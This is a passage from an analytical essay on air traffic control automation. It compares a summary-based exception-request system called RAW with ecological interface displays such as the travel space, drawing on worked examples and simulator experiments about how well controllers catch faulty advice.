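In one case, SAS123 can turn right gently at 14:32 or more sharply at 14:33. Both turns pass 0.8 NM from Sector X and save 2 NM, so the request is the same for both. A pilot has just reported severe turbulence in the area that the gentle turn would cross. The controller would refuse that turn and accept the sharper one, but can't tell from the request which one the software will make. The request also omits the time when the plan uses the margin, which matters if the Sector X controller is handling an emergency until 14:38. A plan that uses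 the margin at 14:40 may be fine, while one that uses it at 14:34 may not.

In the other case, the software has the wrong position for an aircraft. Aircraft broadcast their own positions, and some field studies have found these up to 7.5 NM from the radar position, although others found the broadcasts accurate enough for separation. Suppose an aircraft in Sector X is flying 3 NM beyond the border, level with SAS123, in the same direction and at the same speed, and its broadcast position lags by 7.5 NM. When SAS123 comes within 0.8 NM of the border, the software calculates that the two are √(3.8² + 7.5²) = 8.4 NM apart. The real distance is 3.8 NM, which is a loss of separation. The controller reads "no conflicting traffic detected in Sector X", the same message that would appear if the airspace were empty.

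A longer message would solve the turbulence case, where a few words about the route would be enough, but not the position error, because every figure the software added would come from the same wrong data.

### Errors below the level of the message

The controller can notice the position error only by comparing the message with something else, and the message contains no cue to do so. RAW's designers reply that low-level information stays available on the radar screen.

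That reply is correct, but it helps only if controllers look at the right moments. If 10 requests in 1,000 rest on a wrong position, a controller who checks one request in five against the radar, and spots a wrong position in half of the cases checked, catches one of the ten errors on average. Checking more often would help, but it would use up the time the summary was supposed to save. People also tend to check least when a proposal looks sensible, as the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* did with plausible plans.

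The screen also has to draw on a source separate from the software's. If it showed the same broadcast position the software used, the controller could study it for a minute without noticing an error in it.

For SAS123, the telephone call is probably a better safeguard than the screen, because the controller in Sector X is responsible for the other aircraft and would be likely to object. Other trade-offs don't involve a second person. If the software proposed a shortcut that delayed three flights in the controller's own sector, nobody else would be looking at those flights.

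### Who chooses the two options

The software also determines what the controller compares. In the invented figures for SAS123, the exception appears to save 2 NM because the right turn adds 0.4 NM and the left turn adds 2.4 NM.

But KLM456 could turn instead. If that added 0.7 NM and broke no rule, the exception would save only 0.3 NM over the best plan that follows the rules. The request would still be accurate, since the right turn is 2 NM shorter than the left. But a controller willing to make a phone call to save 2 NM might not make one to save 0.3 NM.

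RAW partly addresses this, since the software has already ruled out changes of speed and altitude. But the controller has to take this on trust, and the reasons may no longer hold when the request appears a few minutes later. RAW's example also includes turns for only one aircraft, SAS123. The designer could reduce the problem by requiring the software to compare the exception with the best plan that needs no exception, whichever aircraft has to move. Even then, a controller who can answer only yes or no cannot propose a different solution.

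### The picture of the traffic and the skill to handle it

Controllers learn where the aircraft are partly by handling them. They give a heading, hear the pilot repeat it and watch the aircraft turn. In RAW the software does this work. After months of deciding about margins, a controller might know the border rules very well but have only a vague idea of the traffic and be slow to resolve a conflict by hand.

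The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Controllers at the Swedish workshop worried about it, and in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices*, Borst, Visser and colleagues report a wider fear in aviation that more intelligent support could weaken controllers' hands-on skills and expertise. Nobody can measure RAW's effect on skills until people have worked with it for a long time, but the worry is reasonable because controllers reported losing skill after the quiet months of the pandemic.

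RAW's designers answer that the controller isn't a passive monitor and doesn't need to know in detail how the software works. They compare this with human colleagues, who trust each other to be competent and to ask when necessary.

The comparison has a weak point. A controller can take over from a colleague because both have trained for the same job and practise it every week. For the larger handovers that RAW is also meant to cover, the controller needs positions, routes and recent practice. Restricting RAW to non-critical matters doesn't remove this need, because if a person is the backup for critical matters, that person will need the skills they have used least.

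### Responsibility and the safe fallback

The controller who approved the exception may be held responsible for a turn they never saw. Klomp finds it almost paradoxical to automate more decisions and actions while expecting people to stay responsible and take over when the automation fails. Klomp thinks either society has to accept that the automation is responsible for its failures, or the automation has to be clear enough for operators to understand it and intervene, and operators have to stay trained in the tasks it has taken over.

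A summary leaves the controller worse off than a full plan would in one respect. Someone who receives a full plan has the chance to check it, even if they don't, but a controller who receives only a goal and a rule, with 90 seconds to reply, has little chance to discover a wrong position. It would be fair to hold that controller responsible for judging the exception badly, but hard to justify blaming them for the wrong position.

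RAW protects against such outcomes mainly by being restricted to non-critical matters with a safe fallback. This works well when the controller misses or refuses a request, since SAS123 then only flies 2 NM further.

It works less well for requests that the controller wrongly approves:

- The fallback applies after silence or a refusal. In the case of the wrong position, the danger follows from a yes.
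- The border margin protects SAS123 against traffic that the software has misjudged. The exception removes part of it.
- The software calculates the fallback from the same data. If the aircraft with the wrong position were on the other side of SAS123, the left turn could be the dangerous one.
- The software also decides from these data whether a matter is non-critical. A predicted distance of 8.4 NM looks harmless, and the real distance of 3.8 NM isn't.

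Short-term conflict alert could still detect the error if it used radar positions, but so late that the controller would face the sudden, stressful takeover that RAW should prevent.

### Ecological interface design

Ecological interface design, the main rival to level alignment, doesn't choose a level for the operator. Vicente and Rasmussen proposed it in 1992 to make industrial plants safer. "Ecological" refers to the environment in which people work. The designer first draws up Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy for the work, then finds a way to show its limits and the links between its levels on the screen, so that the operator can move up and down between them.

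The advantages of this approach over a summary correspond closely to the drawbacks above. Any error in a sensor or a calculation may appear as a mismatch between levels, such as a blocked area on the screen with no aircraft near it. The display shows every option the limits allow, so the operator doesn't depend on the two the software picked. The operator also keeps practising, because the work still involves handling routes and positions.

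A display of limits can also be designed without predicting what the operator will be deciding, because an aircraft's top speed and the 5-mile minimum apply even in situations that no designer foresaw. Level alignment does require that prediction, since someone has to word the requests in advance. The display also suits both experts and beginners, without software having to guess which is at the screen.

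Vicente and Rasmussen worried that operators would go on trusting such a display when the data behind it were wrong. Studies since then have been mostly reassuring. Reising and Sanderson, for example, compared an ecological display of an industrial process with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. People diagnosed failures best when they used the ecological display with a full set of sensors. Borst, Visser and colleagues also cite process control studies in which students gained skill and knowledge over six months with an ecological display, though those studies had several limitations.

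### The travel space, step by step

*Designing for Joint Human-Automation Cognition Through a Shared Representation* (Klomp, Borst and colleagues, 2013) explains the travel space, an ecological display for en-route controllers. The display is for a future system in which every aircraft has to leave the sector at a fixed place and time. When the controller selects an aircraft, it draws the area through which that aircraft could fly and still be on time.

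1. **The reachable area.** The controller can reroute the aircraft by adding one waypoint. This makes the route longer, so the aircraft has to fly faster to arrive on time. The area ends where it would need to exceed its maximum speed.
2. **The blocked areas.** For each possible waypoint, the program checks whether the new route would bring the aircraft within 5 NM of another one. It colours those waypoints as a no-go area.
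3. **The new route.** The controller clicks on a point in the remaining safe area. The program calculates the speed and sends the route to the aircraft once the controller accepts it.

The size of the area follows from simple geometry. If T is the time left until the exit, a waypoint is within reach when

distance to the waypoint + distance from there to the exit ≤ maximum speed × T.

Ignoring the curve of the turns, this region is an ellipse with the aircraft at one focus and the exit at the other. For example, a hypothetical aircraft 100 NM from the exit at 400 knots has 15 minutes left. At its maximum speed of 440 knots, it could cover 110 NM in that time, so a waypoint halfway to the exit can be up to √(55² − 50²), or about 23 NM, off the direct route.

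The picture combines several levels of abstraction, from the agreed exit time and the separation rule to the possible routes and the positions of the aircraft. Klomp and colleagues suggest that software could also place its own proposal inside the safe area, where the controller could accept, veto or change it. The controller would see at a glance if a proposal had little room between two blocked areas.

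SAS123's right turn would be easy to add. The designer could shade the strip within 2.5 NM of Sector X in a different colour from the areas that other aircraft block, to show that a colleague can relax the rule that applies there. The controller would see that the shortest safe route runs through the strip, and whether a turn by KLM456 would avoid it.

### Diagnosing wrong advice

The most relevant experiment on ecological displays and faulty advice is the one from Delft University of Technology, published in 2017, in which participants leaned towards taking control. They used the solution space diagram, a relative of the travel space. It is a ring around the selected aircraft in which each point stands for a heading and a speed. Each of the other aircraft blocks a triangle in the ring. If the tip of the selected aircraft's speed arrow lies inside a triangle, the selected aircraft is in conflict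 with the aircraft that causes that triangle. The triangle points roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, so a person can tell which one it is.

All 16 participants had this diagram. For eight of them, the display also made the links explicit by highlighting an aircraft's triangle when they hovered over the aircraft, and highlighting the aircraft when they clicked on its triangle. The participants were students and staff who already knew the diagram, but none had worked as a controller.

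Participants supervised software that they believed was resolving conflicts and directing aircraft to their exits, but the researchers had scripted its advice. The software would carry out each proposal after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 NM behind its radar position, which made three of the four proposals wrong. The triangles came from the broadcasts and the dots on the screen from radar, so participants could find the fault by noticing that a triangle didn't line up with its aircraft's dot.

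| Measure | With explicit links | p |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the faulty aircraft and the kind of error, complex traffic | Better | 0.046 |
| Rejecting wrong advice | More often | Not significant |
| Time to respond, simple traffic with a fault | Longer | 0.046 |
| Diagrams opened, simple traffic with a fault | More | 0.035 |
| Commands given by hand | 167, against 182 without links | Not significant |

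The links seem to have helped people find out what was wrong, but the evidence is modest. The researchers tested diagnosis in two traffic patterns, and even if the links had no effect, two independent tests would have about a 10% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

Better diagnosis did not lead to clearly better decisions. Participants in both groups often accepted wrong advice, partly because of how the simulator worked. They could steer an aircraft by hand only after the software had given advice about it, whether or not they accepted the advice. Ten of the 16 participants used the accept and reject buttons mainly to gain control, and "accept" was more convenient. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of how many errors participants noticed.

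How people used the links may have mattered more than having them. Three participants started from the triangles near the proposed course and traced them to the aircraft, and two of the three rejected most of the wrong advice. Nobody had taught them this method. Most of the others hovered over one aircraft after another, which takes longer.

The experiment also supports the worry about the software's choice of options. Participants with links gave 39 commands that changed only speed, compared with 24 in the other group, and the researchers think the links let them see more solutions than the one proposed. Some were frustrated because they wanted to move a different aircraft. A controller who received only the request about SAS123 might never think of moving another aircraft.

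Because everyone had the diagram, the experiment can't show whether an ecological display is better than a summary for catching errors. It does suggest that a designer shouldn't rely on the display alone, because beyond about 50 NM, even an error of 7.5 NM shifts a triangle too little for people to see.

### Working close to the limits

Ecological displays have their own dangers, and Klomp's experiments with the travel space show one. In the first experiment, four doctoral students, four professionals in air traffic research and four controllers (two of them still in training) rerouted aircraft in a simulated sector. All the traffic was at one altitude, and the simulation ran at four times normal speed. In 1,116 flights there were two losses of separation and one entry into a restricted area, none of which happened to the controllers.

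Klomp also measured how well each route would withstand a disturbance. For every second of a flight, the program tried 561 combinations of a change in heading and a change in speed, each lasting two minutes, and counted how many would cause no conflict. On average, the controllers' traffic scored significantly higher than the other two groups' traffic. The controllers kept larger distances between aircraft and made more, smaller corrections. The other groups sometimes sent aircraft through narrow gaps because the display marked those gaps as safe. The controllers trusted the display less, and one mentioned the many "close calls" between aircraft.

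In the second experiment, the display also marked cautionary zones inside the safe area, where separation would exceed the minimum by less than 1 NM or the aircraft would have to fly within 10 knots of its maximum speed. Eight new participants, all students or research professionals, worked through the same scenarios and handled 744 flights with no safety events.

The fair comparison is with the eight students and professionals in the first experiment. Each participant handled 93 flights, so those eight also handled 744, with three events. If the zones had made no difference, all three events would still have fallen in the first experiment by chance one time in eight. The robustness measure is stronger evidence. Average robustness rose significantly in both groups (p < 0.01), Klomp no longer found a statistically significant difference from the controllers' level, and the flights did not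 become significantly longer. However, different people took part in the two experiments, and a comparison with only four controllers could easily miss a real difference.

The display had presented a limit as if everything on the safe side were equally good, and RAW's requests could encourage controllers to think in a similar way. Each time controllers agree to one, they give up part of a margin for an obvious saving, at a risk that is hard to see. After many harmless exceptions, they may start to see 0.8 NM from the border as normal.

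### What it costs to show everything

Ecological displays need training. Klomp's participants had 20 minutes of it, and the general view afterwards was that they needed more. The Delft researchers admitted only people who already knew the diagram, and wrote that such displays are not intuitive by default. Klomp accepts this because air traffic control is complex, and a display that leaves out the complexity would omit information an expert needs.

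Clutter is harder to accept, because it affects trained people too. Participants couldn't always tell which aircraft had caused a blocked area. Klomp tried drawing contour lines for several margin sizes, found the result too crowded to use, and kept only the cautionary zones. The travel space can also cover other traffic, so it appears only when the controller selects an aircraft. A controller who works this way may concentrate on one flight and lose track of the others.

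"All levels" also covers only what the designer has included. Klomp's display left out aircraft that hadn't yet entered the sector, and some caused unexpected conflicts when they arrived. It also treated every predicted route as certain, ignored wind and didn't support changes of altitude. A controller who knew about turbulence could still avoid it more easily than with the summary, because the display showed where each route went. But an ecological display can also mislead someone who assumes that nothing else matters in an area shown as safe.

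More insight doesn't always produce better traffic either. In Klomp's third experiment, 12 people kept all the aircraft separated, but some merged them into tidy streams that lengthened the routes. In *Design of an Ecological Interface for Flow-Based Perturbation Management* (ten Brink, 2017), five people influenced an automatic route planner through an ecological display. They could usually make the planner do what they wanted, but in most cases the result was neither more robust nor more efficient than the planner's own. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but a person who understands the software's plan may still be unable to improve it.

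### Summary, detail on request, or everything at once

A designer can combine a bare summary with the detail of a full ecological display. The software could state the request about SAS123 as a goal and a rule, and open the lower levels when the controller asks for them. One click might draw both turns on the radar screen with the nearby traffic in Sector X, and another might open the travel space. The table compares this design with a summary alone and with a full display for every request, on the invented assumptions that a summary takes 10 seconds to read, that a full display takes 40, and that a controller with 12 requests an hour opens the detail for one in four.

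| | Summary only | Lower levels on request | All levels at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per hour | 2 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Wrong position | Not visible | Visible if the controller opens the detail | Visible, but easy to miss |
| Options | The two that the software compares | More, once the controller looks | All that the display's model includes |
| Practice with routes and positions | Little | Some | Most |
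| Training and clutter | Least | Training for both forms, clutter only when open | Most |

Detail on request looks like the best arrangement for routine matters because it keeps most of the time saved by the summary. However, the controller has to know when to ask. The arrangement handles the turbulence case much better than the wrong position, because a controller who has heard about turbulence has a reason to look at the route, while one who reads "no conflicting traffic detected" does not.

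The software could cover part of this gap by opening the detail automatically in certain cases, such as when an aircraft's radar and broadcast positions differ by more than a mile. To do that, it must keep the two sources separate. *Designing for shared cognition in air traffic management* proposes a single representation of the work for both the display and the automation, which should make it easier to move between levels of automation. It would also keep the summary consistent with the detail. But if the display and the automation also use the same data, they will match even when both are wrong.

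Opening the detail for a random one in ten requests, at quiet moments, would give the controller some practice in judging routes and let the air traffic service estimate how often the summaries were misleading. With 12 requests an hour and 30 extra seconds for each one opened, this would take about 36 seconds an hour.

Klomp sketches a closer combination, in which the software marks two points in the travel space, each showing a route, and labels them with the goals those routes would achieve, "robust" and "efficient". The controller selects one or rejects both. If the controller doesn't answer within ten seconds, the software leaves the conflict to the controller. Klomp presents this as an illustration and doubts that it would improve performance or safety, because earlier studies found that people who approve a machine's choices can be less aware of the situation than people who work by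 hand.

For SAS123, the designer could use part of this idea by drawing the two turns on the radar screen whenever the request appears. Two lines add little clutter, and they would let the controller see immediately whether the right turn crosses the turbulence. The full travel space seems worth the time it takes to read when the controller doubts the proposal or wants to move another aircraft. It would also be the better starting point for a problem no designer had foreseen, because nobody would have written a summary for it.
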